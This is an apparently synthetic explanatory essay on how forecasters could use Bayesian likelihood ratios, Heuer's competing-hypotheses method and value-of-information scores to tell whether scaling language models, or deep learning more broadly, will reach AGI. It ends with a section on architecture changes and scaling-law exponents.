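# Observations that would tell the broad prosaic AGI thesis from the narrow one

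## The broad and the narrow thesis

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, a machine that can do the range of thinking and work that a human can, including tasks nobody prepared it for. Prosaic AGI is AGI that people would build with methods like those they already have, without first learning anything fundamental about how intelligence works. Some researchers who consider prosaic AGI possible expect deep learning, the family of techniques behind most recent progress in AI, to reach AGI in some form. Others expect one product of deep learning, the large language model used in today's chatbots and coding assistants, to reach it once companies have made it large enough and trained it long enough.

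The broad thesis is that some form of deep learning can reach AGI without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. The narrow thesis is that scaling the present recipe for making language models can reach AGI. A person can accept the broad thesis and think the narrow one badly wrong. The labels "broad" and "narrow" are for convenience, since people who hold these positions in print use other names for them or none.

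### The methods in dispute

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, arranged in successive layers. To train one, a programmer feeds it examples, measures the error in its output and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error. The programmer repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, many times. Deep learning means doing this with networks that have many layers.

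Language models use the transformer, a network design from 2017 for handling sequences. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and for each token the network computes how much each earlier token should influence it. The first and broadest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token at every position in an enormous body of text. If it gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its error is −log *p*, which is close to zero when the model was confident and right, and very large when it was confident and wrong. Since people wrote most of the text, a model that does well at this has learned to continue a passage as a person would, and researchers also call pretraining imitation learning.

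In reinforcement learning, the model tries something and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Sebastian Raschka's *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* describes the version that was introduced with chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on examples, then use reinforcement learning to steer it towards the style of answer that people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preference with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the method of choice when the only feedback is success or failure, as in code generation and mathematical problem solving. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned,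 largely through RLVR, to write out intermediate steps (its chain of thought) before it answers.

The present language-model recipe combines pretraining, reinforcement learning, long context and tools. A model's weights normally stay fixed after release. Anything the model learns during a conversation is held in its context window, the text it can process at once, and is lost when the window clears unless an outside tool has stored it.

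### Christiano's definition

The word "prosaic" comes from Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. In November 2016 he published an essay about the possibility of an AGI that "doesn't reveal any fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence". In a roundup, *My recent posts*, he listed the essay as "Prosaic AI control" and described the case as having no "unknown unknowns".

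In Christiano's loose sketch of such a machine, a large neural network might reproduce the fast, intuitive part of human thought, and engineers could couple it to simple mechanisms such as memory and attention. He thought reinforcement learning was the most likely way to train a superhuman version, because pushing other frameworks past human level would itself take new ideas. He left the architecture, optimization strategies and auxiliary objectives for builders to work out later. The transformer did not yet exist. His working test was whether someone could already write code that might work, given enough computing power and a lot of tuning. He put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10%.

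Christiano's definition limits how new the ideas may be but barely restricts the components, so a future system could share no component with a 2026 chatbot and still be prosaic. This is much nearer the broad thesis than the narrow one. The word's meaning has since shifted, partly because every technique becomes ordinary once people have used it for a while. Many now take "prosaic" to mean the techniques already in use, scaled far enough, which is close to the narrow thesis.

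### Two theses, three cases

Gwern's essay *Scaling Hypothesis* contains a strong form of the broad thesis, that intelligence is "just" simple neural units and learning algorithms, which become general when applied to diverse experience on a large enough scale. Language models can be evidence for this view, but it doesn't depend on them. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* argues against the narrow thesis, which it describes as the belief that AGI will come from "basically just scaling up the techniques used in recent large language models", with relatively minor additions or changes of architecture. The opposing view in that essay is that AGI needs substantial new insights, even if those could arrive quickly.

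The terms "broad" and "narrow" avoid confusion with "strong" and "weak", which already name two claims about scaling. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) use "weak" for the claim that a model's error rate falls as a power law of the computing power put into it, and "strong" for the claim that new cognitive abilities unexpectedly emerge as the error falls. They argue that experiments could refute the weak claim but not the strong one, because the strong claim never specifies which abilities will emerge or when. The same objection applies to the narrow thesis, because its defenders can nearly always respond to a failure by asking for one more round of scaling.

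Language models are a kind of deep learning, so if the narrow thesis is true the broad one is true as well. It follows that no observation can favour the broad thesis against the narrow one as such, since the narrow thesis is one of the ways for the broad one to be right. Three exclusive cases make the contest clearer:

- **N**: the narrow thesis is true, and scaling the language-model recipe can reach AGI.
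- **D**: deep learning suffices, but scaling language models does not.
- **O**: neither suffices.

The probability of the broad thesis is the sum of the probabilities of N and D. Suppose someone gives N 40%, D 40% and O 20%, and a year of disappointing language models moves her to 20%, 60% and 20%. Her confidence in the narrow thesis has halved, but her confidence in the broad one is still 80%. Most of the interesting evidence likewise helps to distinguish N from D, and its strength depends on how probable the observation was under each.

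The line between D and O is less clear than the line between N and D, because there is no agreed measure of how new an idea must be to count as fundamental. A discovery that seems revolutionary when it appears may ten years later seem like another way of training a network.

### What counts as leaving the recipe

The border between N and D needs to be set in advance, because otherwise the losing side can redraw it. It depends mostly on three questions about a system: whether the network design has changed, whether the training objective has changed, and whether most of the system's competence still comes from predicting human-made data.

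One changed answer is too little to count as a departure. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* describes people who hold the narrow thesis as already allowing for changes of architecture. Developers have also extended the objective twice, first with human feedback and then with RLVR, and people still call the systems language models. Two changed answers are a reasonable threshold. For example, a system with a new objective whose competence no longer comes mainly from human data has little in common with a language model beyond the hardware. The threshold is a convention, but it classifies the awkward cases sensibly.

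*Multimodal models* take in images, sound or video along with text. They generally keep the same design and still learn mostly by predicting recorded material that people produced, so they fit the recipe. Critics of the narrow thesis agree. Steven Byrnes, for example, who studies what he calls brain-like AGI and its dangers, defines "LLM" in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) broadly enough to include multimodal input, later training stages and tools. A system that learned chiefly from raw video would be harder to place, because footage of a falling cup is human-made only in that a person filmed it. If the system also learned from the results of its own actions, it would differ from the recipe in a second way.

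Outsiders can only guess how much of the computing budget now goes to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes first put the share at more than half, from vague memory, then changed it to 20% after a reader passed on an AI system's guess. His argument does not depend on the share. He argues that pretraining corrects the model at every token, whereas RLVR gives only a pass or a fail at the end of a long attempt, so it provides far less information per hour of computing. He contrasts this with AlphaZero, the 2017 system that learned board games by playing against itself. It started with no human games and, within 72-hour training runs, surpassed what chess and Go players had worked out over centuries. A language model instead learns what humans have worked out by imitating them, and RLVR then adjusts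 the result.

Readers objected that some bits of information matter more than others. A model's factual knowledge takes up a great many bits and its general reasoning skill perhaps very few, but those few may matter more. Byrnes accepts that the small change makes models much better at what companies care about. He gives an example of how a small change can look like a large one. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row, and the pretrained model gets each step right 10% of the time. Its chance of finishing is 0.1 to the power of 20, which is effectively zero. If RLVR raises the success rate for each step to 95%, that chance becomes 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. This looks like a new ability to an outsider, although the pretrained model could already get each step right some of the time.

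*RL in Name Only?* makes a related mathematical argument. In the usual formulation, the "state" of the learning problem is just the text produced so far, and the paper claims that such assumptions leave a problem so degenerate that it hardly needs the apparatus of reinforcement learning. Byrnes adds that chains of thought remain mostly legible, which he would not expect if RLVR had transformed the models. This is weaker evidence than it looks because, as a commenter pointed out, a mathematician's notes are also legible, though much of the thinking never reaches the page. Another reader suspected that the studies of early reasoning models explain less each year. Either way, RLVR falls inside the border, because pass-or-fail training is already part of the recipe. Even if trial and error came to supply most of the competence, only the answer about data would change, and people who bet on scaling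 existing methods would still have been right.

A language model's added memory may be a database of what users have said, a scratchpad, or a longer context window. None of these changes the weights, and all of them stay within the recipe. Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) that they do not amount to "real" continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after deployment. He reserves the term for permanent changes to the weights that install new ways of thinking as well as new facts. He thinks no system of notes could replace the 20 years in which a 15-year-old becomes an expert. One reader replied that a system that had filled its database with the contents of a thousand textbooks that nobody had written yet would surely have kept learning.

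That dispute is about a word. The border depends on how the model learns if a company keeps updating its weights after release. Ordinary next-token training on the model's own logs changes only the data, but learning from a new kind of signal also changes the objective, so the system no longer follows the recipe.

Many who hold the narrow thesis say that if AGI does need another paradigm, language models will find it. Byrnes doubts this, and expects language models to help with the discovery much as PyTorch (a programming library for neural networks) and Google have helped with earlier ones. Even if language models do find it, he is not sure that he cares, because his concern is the world after the new method arrives, whoever found it. His second point suggests classifying the new system by asking the three questions about the system itself. If two of the answers have changed, it is not a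 language model, even if a language model wrote all its code. The distinction matters for predicting how the resulting machine will learn and behave, but not for predicting only when AGI will arrive.

In practice, developers may cross the border in small steps. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that people would probably combine an early, weak version of any new method with language models, so it would join the existing trend gradually.

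### The common ancestor

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) lists the landmark discoveries that led to current language models: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (an early layered network) in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, RLHF and chatbots in 2022, and chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024. If these are branchings in an evolutionary tree, any two of today's chatbots have a very recent common ancestor. Alexander asks which common ancestor AGI will share with today's language models.

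If the latest common ancestor of AGI and today's language models dated from 2022 or 2024, AGI would have come out of the current recipe. If that ancestor were the deep learning of 2010, AGI would be the kind that D describes, and an older ancestor would point to O. A 2017 ancestor would be ambiguous, because a transformer that learned from something other than human text would share little with language models except the architecture.

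Alexander expects AGI to use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning. He says the computer scientist Yann LeCun, a sceptic, thinks the first AGIs may use deep learning but will not be language models, which is D. He says another sceptic, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, thinks they will combine insights from deep learning with something else, which is closer to O.

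Byrnes is harder to place. His central claim is that "LLMs are the wrong algorithm class" and will never carry out large open-ended projects on their own, whatever developers add in data, RLVR or surrounding software. He thinks a fairly simple core of intelligence remains undiscovered, and that a machine with it might need only one consumer gaming chip to train. His evidence is that the human cortex is, as he describes it, a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings, and that the same brain design took humans from the savannah to farming, computers and rockets. An undiscovered core of intelligence is a fundamentally new idea by Christiano's wording, which puts Byrnes in O. But his standard examples of the right kind of learner include AlphaZero and a 2013 Atari-playing network, both products of deep learning, so the missing core might look like D once someone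 found it.

The cortex shows that some algorithm other than a language model can produce general intelligence, but it cannot show that language models will fall short of it. Byrnes states that belief in *Foom & Doom 1* and says he is not arguing for it there. He still held it in 2026, though he conceded in the comments on his later essay that he found it tricky to turn it into concrete predictions about what future language models will fail to do. This is a real obstacle to finding signposts, because the claim most opposed to N comes from someone who cannot easily say what would count against it.

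### Whether scaling would suffice, and whether it is the route taken

N is a claim about what would happen if people kept scaling language models. N does not depend on whether they do, or on whether AGI first arrives that way. It could be true even if a laboratory reached AGI by a quicker method while language models were still a few years short. Companies could also spend years scaling language models even if D holds.

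Alexander gives a reason to expect this. He argues that while language models keep improving with scale, frontier companies don't need a new paradigm and won't risk pursuing one. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try existing proposals, after which progress resumes from where it stopped. If he is right, the fact that every large company is scaling language models is weak evidence for N, because they would do the same under D until scaling stopped working.

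He also denies that AGI would be far off if N failed. He uses Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. In the rule's simplest form, something of age *a* has a probability of *a*/(*a* + *t*) of lasting more than *t* further years, so the median remaining time is *a*, with a 25% chance of less than *a*/3. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for the next advance of that size is nine years, with a 25% chance that it comes within three. For deep learning, which is sixteen years old, the figures are sixteen and about five, which match Alexander's. A forecast based only on age deserves little trust, but the rule does show that "language models are not enough" and "AGI is a long way off" are different claims that need different evidence.

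"Would suffice" also needs a limit on resources. Byrnes grants in his essay on continual learning that an ideal imitation learner with unlimited computing power could copy any learning process. Without a limit, then, N is close to trivially true. The version worth arguing about is limited to the computing power and data that people could actually assemble.

### What AGI has to be able to do

One common definition of AGI is a system that can do nearly all the work a person can do through a computer. A stricter definition adds physical skill. Byrnes requires both. His AGI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. It could also learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot well within a few hours, as a person can.

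The choice of standard for AGI shifts probability between N and D before any evidence comes in. Language models have an obvious path to remote work, much of which is text and code, but a much less obvious path to handling objects. If the standard is remote work, slow progress in robotics is weak evidence about N, and a breakthrough by robots that learned without a language model would not refute it. If AGI includes physical skill, both results matter a good deal as evidence about N.

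Many who expect language models to reach AGI answer that powerful future models will do the research needed to invent good robot-control algorithms. Byrnes replies that a real AGI would already be such an algorithm. Their answer also has a problem on the stricter reading. If a language model has to design a different kind of learner before anything can fold laundry, the system that meets the definition may no longer be a language model.

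A definition of AGI can also require the ability to learn. Byrnes holds that AGI is more about being able to work things out from scratch than about knowing them. By that standard, a model with fixed weights could do every existing office job and still not be AGI. Someone who defines AGI only by job performance would call the same model AGI and treat its inability to learn after release as an engineering detail.

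## How an observation can separate the two theses

Nobody can directly test whether language models will reach AGI without building it, so for now people argue from partial signs, such as a disappointing year or a large investment in a rival method. Bayes' rule determines how much a sign should change the probabilities of three cases: scaling language models is enough (N), deep learning is enough but scaling language models is not (D), or neither is enough (O).

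### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of N against D are the probability of N divided by the probability of D. Write P(E | N) for the probability of an observation E if N is true. The rule is then:

P(N | E) / P(D | E) = [P(N) / P(D)] × [P(E | N) / P(E | D)]

The left side is the odds after the observation, and the first bracket is the odds before it. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 3 triples the odds of N, a ratio of 1/3 cuts them to a third, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. Even an astonishing event has a ratio of 1 if it is equally likely under both theses.

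With three cases, the forecaster multiplies each case's prior probability by the probability of the observation in that case, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose progress in language models stalls for a year. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | N | D | O | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Probability of a stall in this case | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | |
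| Product of the two rows above | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Probability after the stall | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1 |

The odds of N against D have gone from 1:1 to 1:3. The probability of the broad thesis (N and D together) has also dropped, from 0.80 to 0.67, because a stall is even more likely if deep learning as a whole is inadequate.

Evidence against the narrow thesis doesn't always lower the probability of the broad one. The broad thesis loses probability only when the observation is more likely under O than, on average, under N and D. Suppose a quite different kind of deep-learning system overtakes the language models, an outcome with probability 0.2 under N, 0.6 under D and 0.1 under O. With the same priors, N falls to 0.24, much as before, but the broad thesis rises to 0.94.

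A record score by a language model on a hard mathematics test might have probability 0.9 under N, 0.8 under D and 0.4 under O. Observing it would raise the probability of the broad thesis from 0.80 to 0.89, so it is decent evidence that deep learning works. But it would move the odds of N against D only from 1 to 1.125. Much of the public argument about language models concerns events like this, which should sway someone who doubts deep learning altogether but hardly affect the view of someone who expects a different kind of deep learning to succeed instead.

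The probabilities that go into the rule are judgements, and they need as much argument as the conclusion. For example, a shortage of chips or electricity could cause a year's stall even if N is true. If that possibility raises the probability of a stall under N from 0.2 to 0.4, the likelihood ratio in favour of D falls from 3 to 1.5, and the probability of N ends at 0.29 instead of 0.17.

### Evidence from what has not happened

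Often the evidence is that something has not happened. Suppose a milestone would arrive at a steady rate of 0.5 a year under N and 0.1 a year under D. At a steady rate *r*, the probability that it has not arrived after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). After two years this is 0.37 under N and 0.82 under D, so the milestone's absence favours D by about 2.2 to 1. After five years the ratio would be about 7.4 to 1. Each month multiplies the ratio by only about 1.03, so this evidence is easy to overlook as it builds up.

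How strongly an arrival favours N also depends on the wait. An arrival on the first day would favour N by 5 to 1, the ratio of the two rates. After two years it would favour N by only about 2.2 to 1, because the wait itself is evidence for D, and after four years the two effects roughly cancel. By this reckoning, a milestone that arrives after four years gives the narrow thesis almost no support, even if its supporters predicted it.

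All this assumes that people would hear about the milestone. Richards Heuer, who wrote for the CIA, discusses this problem in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Before India's nuclear tests of 1998, American intelligence agencies had reported no indication that India would test soon. Heuer criticizes them for treating an unproven hypothesis as disproved, without asking whether they could realistically expect to see preparations if India was hiding them.

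AI companies also keep some of their work secret. If outsiders would learn of only half of the milestones reached in the two years, the probability of hearing nothing is 0.68 under N and 0.91 under D, so hearing nothing favours D by only 1.3 to 1. The absence of news is stronger evidence for milestones a company would want to advertise, such as a product that does a whole job unaided, than for changes inside a model that it would rather hide from competitors.

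### Evidence that fits everything

Heuer's method, which the National Academies describe as perhaps the best-known structured technique in intelligence analysis, starts by listing all the reasonable hypotheses. The analyst draws a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. She then goes through it row by row, marking whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each hypothesis. Heuer contrasts this with the usual habit of choosing a favourite explanation and collecting evidence for it.

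Heuer calls what the rows show diagnosticity. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness, because many illnesses cause one. In his worked example, analysts in 1993 are asking whether Iraq will retaliate for an American bombing raid. A public statement by Saddam Hussein has no diagnostic value, since he might say the same thing whatever he intended. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents have some, since they are more likely if Iraq is going to retaliate. An AI executive's confidence in his company's models resembles Saddam's statement, because the executive has reason to express it whether N or D is true.

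Heuer allows the analyst to replace the marks with the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. These probabilities make up the likelihood ratio. His other main advice is to look for evidence that refutes a hypothesis rather than evidence that agrees with it. This is harder to apply here because N and D both allow for good years and bad ones, so no single observation short of AGI itself is likely to refute either. The sensible way to adapt the advice is to look for observations that one thesis makes improbable.

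The speed of AI progress does not by itself separate N from D. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) uses tests by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by the time a person would need for them. It forecasts that this length will double about every 170 days, reaching two weeks around the start of 2028 for tasks that a model completes half the time. Someone who holds N will expect the length to keep rising, but so will someone who holds D and thinks that language models have a ceiling somewhere above two-week tasks. The trend can separate the two theses only if the second person says roughly at what length the growth should slow.

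### Thresholds and definitions

Few people say in advance what observation would count against their view. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) complain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that public debates about AI are full of bold claims but rarely end in precise forecasts that could turn out false. Without a threshold fixed beforehand, people can read the same slow improvement as support for almost any expectation. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how expectations of early AGI spread through the field after the first reasoning models, subsided in the second half of 2025 and returned in early 2026. The article remarks that throughout this period AI had "just gradually but relentlessly been getting a bit more useful every month".

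"Language models stall", the observation in the table above, is too vague to be a good signpost. A usable version needs a named measure, a threshold below which improvement counts as a stall, a date, and someone to decide whether a stall has occurred. It also needs a check for false alarms. For example, if models already score 98% on the chosen test, their scores will flatten even if the models keep improving. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and judge predictions, included such a check in its procedure for writing questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the institute's writers drafted several versions of each question and looked for hypothetical cases in which the answer would be "yes" or "no" for the wrong reason.

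A precise test can still fail to separate two theses. *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty* proposes unusually definite tests. One is whether the quickest training runs of mid-2027 take a quarter of the time that equally large runs took eighteen months earlier, without a new generation of chips. According to the essay, a positive result would be strong evidence that software alone can speed up AI research. A commenter pointed out that a company could get the same result by using a larger cluster. The test's likelihood ratio may therefore be close to 1.

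AI 2027, a detailed scenario of progress from 2025 through 2027, offers a more useful test because its forecasters published quantitative predictions and later graded them. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put actual progress on those measures at about 65% of the scenario's pace. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a later estimate of 70–90%. Both figures are evidence against the scenario's schedule, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the eventual AGI will be a language model.

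A definition can drift, as a threshold can. Suppose companies reach AGI with a system that learns mainly by acting in the world and has a new training objective. By the border set out earlier, this outcome falls under D, but a supporter of N might reply that it was only the next step in scaling. If he would have said the same of any successful system, then no success by deep learning could have counted against his view, and his thesis has become the broad one under another name. Supporters of D can do the reverse by deciding, after a language model succeeds, that all its reinforcement learning and tools had made it something else.

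Ordinary descriptions of the path to AGI can be vague enough to fit both N and D. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, expect the remaining distance to AGI to require mostly "business-as-usual research and engineering". A believer in N could agree, and so could a believer in D who regards inventing new training methods as a research laboratory's usual business. Heuer permits an analyst to reword her hypotheses partway through, and sometimes she should, if the original wording was muddled. But she then has to reassess the probability of all the evidence under the new wording, including evidence that came in before the change. She can't count support for a precise version of N as support for a vague one.

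### Signposts that depend on one another

If two observations are independent within each case, their likelihood ratios multiply. When they are not, the ratio for the second has to take the first as given:

P(A and B | N) / P(A and B | D) = [P(A | N) / P(A | D)] × [P(B | A, N) / P(B | A, D)]

Suppose a stall in language models favours D by 3 to 1, and the departure of leading researchers to work on other methods would, on its own, also favour D by 3 to 1. If the researchers left because of the stall, the two observations together favour D by less than 9 to 1. Researchers would probably respond to a stall in the same way under N, so their departure adds little evidence once the stall is known.

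The same problem arises when one kind of observation repeats. D includes versions in which language models reach their ceiling soon and versions in which they reach it late. Suppose these are equally probable, and the chance of a stall in any given year is 0.9 with an early ceiling and 0.3 with a late one. The average chance under D is then 0.6, as in the table. If the chance under N is 0.2, a first year without a stall favours N by 0.8 to 0.4, or 2 to 1. But that year also makes an early ceiling much less plausible, so D now mostly predicts a late one. A second year without a stall therefore favours N by only about 1.3 to 1, and the two years together favour it by about 2.6 to 1 rather than 4 to 1.

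D can legitimately shift towards a later ceiling gradually like this, because it included the late version from the start and lost probability when the early one failed. This shift also explains why, after years of steady progress, a determined sceptic may change his mind less than an enthusiast thinks he should.

The scoring rule in *Five Hinge-Questions* does not separate the two theses well. Optimistic answers to three of its five questions are meant to imply AGI in the late 2020s, and pessimistic answers to any two are meant to delay it past 2040. The essay also says that the questions are not independent. For example, continued growth in hardware and algorithms would make self-improving software more plausible, which would make a jump in economic value more likely. Three favourable answers might therefore be largely one piece of evidence. The questions also all concern timing, so a very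 fast D could score as well on them as a fast N.

### Choosing which questions to ask

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to measure in advance how informative the answer to a question would be. Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of prediction, about whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000. Each interviewee gave a probability, then named plausible earlier events that would change it substantially. These events and the revised probabilities, arranged in chronological order, form a conditional tree. The team turned the suggestions into 75 questions with definite rules for deciding the answer.

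The score for a question is its value of information (VOI). Let *c* be the event in the question and *U* the ultimate outcome of interest. Then:

VOI = P(*c*) × KL[P(*U* | *c*), P(*U*)] + P(not *c*) × KL[P(*U* | not *c*), P(*U*)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a change from probability *q* to probability *p* on a yes-or-no question, it equals *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)). It is zero if the answer doesn't change the probability. The researchers divide the VOI by the value of learning the ultimate outcome, so a score of 100% would mean that answering the question is as informative as learning that outcome.

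Nobody in the study asked about N and D, but the method can easily be applied to them. If we set O aside and give N and D a probability of 50% each, then under the earlier illustrative probabilities a question about a stall scores about 12% of the maximum, and a question about the record mathematics score about 1.4%. An event with a 1% chance under D and a 0.01% chance under N would shift the odds a hundredfold if it happened. But a question about that event scores only 0.5%, because it almost certainly won't happen and its absence would barely change the odds. McCaslin and colleagues found that interviewees tended to propose dramatic but improbable events, even though the instructions asked for events with at least a 10% chance.

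Eight superforecasters rated a shortlist of questions from the interviews along with popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. But the most informative question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments responding ineffectually, scored 6.3%, and the most informative popular question scored 0.28%. These results suggest that 12% is a high estimate for a single question and that most signposts people discuss provide very little information, though extinction is a different subject with much lower probabilities.

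The study is small, and the eight raters disagreed widely. For every question, at least one respondent expected to learn little or nothing from the answer. The scores also record how people think they would change their minds, and they may not do so when the questions resolve in 2030. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on a public forecasting site, lets anyone forecast extinction conditional on each of four of the best indicators.

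*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises a related exercise at the Institute, in which 22 people, half of them worried about an AI catastrophe and half sceptical, discussed their disagreement over eight weeks. One of the best questions they found was expected to close the gap between a typical pair by 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities are often debated, but questions about them turned out to be weak at narrowing the gap. The Institute explains the modest result by saying that if one question could bring the two sides together, they would probably disagree less already. Supporters of N and D may similarly agree about most of the next few years and differ about what comes afterwards.

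The Institute acknowledges that it doesn't know how far its questions overlap. In the study of conditional trees, McCaslin and colleagues accounted for overlap among four questions by asking the superforecasters for the probability of each of the 16 possible combinations of answers, and for the probability of extinction given each one. The number of combinations doubles with every added question, so six signposts would need 64. For most purposes, a forecaster will have to group related signposts and make a rough judgement about each group.

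### Newman's indicators

In January 2025 Steve Newman, who writes a newsletter about AI, published *Are we on the brink of AGI?*, which he also posted as *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* He defined AGI as AI that can replace people cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity, and described the slowest and fastest scenarios for reaching it that he could defend. In the slow scenario, reasoning models keep improving but only on self-contained problems with clear answers, and by 2035 the world is not drastically different. In the fast scenario, synthetic training data and AI-assisted research drive rapid progress, although he could not see AGI arriving before the end of 2028 without some extra luck. He then listed signs that would show which scenario was unfolding, and expected progress on nearly all of them in 2026 if it was the fast one.

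Newman's fast and slow scenarios do not correspond to N and D respectively, because he thinks both need breakthroughs. In the slow scenario, overcoming the limits of reasoning models and agents takes advances on the scale of the transformer, which come only every few years. In the fast scenario, at least one major breakthrough comes every year, and he suspects that these must include continuous learning. The scenarios differ in how often researchers find new methods, and both could be versions of D, depending on what those methods are.

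N can be slow, too, because scaling could be sufficient and still take until the late 2030s if power stations and chip factories take that long to build. D could be fast if a laboratory finds a better kind of learner next year.

The table tests five of Newman's signs of fast progress. The probabilities are again illustrative, and a ratio above 1 favours N.

| Sign of fast progress | Probability under N | Probability under D | Ratio |
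|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on data centres keeps growing geometrically | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| AI spreads beyond early adopters | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| A larger model improves on many fronts at once | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Reasoning gains extend to tasks without clear right answers | 0.7 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| A breakthrough enables continuous learning | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Spending, which Newman includes as a measure of resources and of the big companies' confidence, is close to useless for telling the two theses apart, because companies would keep scaling for a while under D too. Adoption is only a little better, because a language model can be a very valuable product without being on the way to AGI. He adds that adoption might lag for reasons such as regulation and inertia, which would also weaken any argument based on a lack of adoption.

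The larger model is a fairer test, but its failure would count against N less than it might seem, because reinforcement learning could still produce rapid gains even if the increase in size was disappointing. Whether reasoning extends to messy problems looks like the best test on the list. If recent gains come mainly from trial and error with automatic checks, someone who holds D has reason to expect smaller gains on problems that can't be checked automatically, whereas N requires language models to overcome that limit somehow.

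Continuous learning would count against N, because a new learning method is more likely to appear if language models have run into trouble and companies are looking for one. Newman, however, treats it as a sign of speed. If all five signs appeared and were independent, the first four would favour N by about 6 to 1, and continuous learning would cut that to about 3 to 1. The first four overlap a good deal, so the true ratio would be lower.

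The last row also depends on what the breakthrough turns out to be. Newman's example of a major breakthrough is the reasoning model, which was developed from the language-model recipe and remains part of it. Continuous learning could be developed the same way, and it would support D only if the new system fell outside that recipe.

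## Changes in model architecture at frontier laboratories

Most new language models change the network's design in some way, and the changes have grown larger since 2025. They help to decide between N and D only if they take a system outside the language-model recipe. For years they plainly did not. Raschka notes in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* that GPT-2 from 2019 and the leading open models of 2024 and 2025 are very similar in structure, apart from refinements such as a newer way of encoding word order.

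A transformer is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. The smallest changes to this architecture make one of these parts more efficient. Larger changes replace most of the attention with another kind of memory, or let the model generate the tokens of a passage in any order. The largest changes remove token prediction.

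### Multipliers and exponents

To compare two designs, researchers train each at several sizes and fit a curve to the results. A common form of the curve is:

L = E + a(kC)^(−α)

L is the loss, the average of −log *p* over tokens of text the model has not seen. C is the computing power used in training. E is the loss that would remain however large C became, partly because nobody can predict every next word. The constant *a* sets the size of the part of the loss that training can remove, and the exponent α sets how quickly that part shrinks as C grows. The compute multiplier *k* is 1 for the old design, and a new design with *k* = 2 does as well as the old one would with twice the computing power.

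A new design can improve *k* or α, with very different effects. Suppose the old design has E = 1, *a* = 1 and α = 0.1. One new design doubles *k*, and another raises α to 0.12 without changing *k*.

| Computing power C | Loss, old design | Loss with *k* = 2 | Loss with α = 0.12 | Multiplier that would equal the new α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 1.933 | 2.000 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.794 | 1.741 | 1.759 | 1.6 |
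| 100 | 1.631 | 1.589 | 1.575 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.501 | 1.468 | 1.437 | 4.0 |

Doubling *k* has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, so a company whose computing power doubles every year would have reached the same loss a year later anyway. The steeper exponent gives no advantage at C = 1, but it is equivalent to four times as much computing power at C = 1,000, and the advantage keeps growing with C. This complicates the search for signposts, because at a hundredth of the starting computing power the same design would perform worse than the old one, as if 60% of its chips were idle, and a laboratory could discard it after a small trial.

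The move from LSTMs to transformers in language modelling was a change of the second kind. The LSTM (long short-term memory), the standard network for text before transformers, reads one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI trained both designs on the same text. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage about as well as the transformers, but their predictions stopped improving after roughly the first hundred tokens of context, while the transformers' kept improving. The gap also widened as the models grew, so it can't be expressed as a fixed multiplier.

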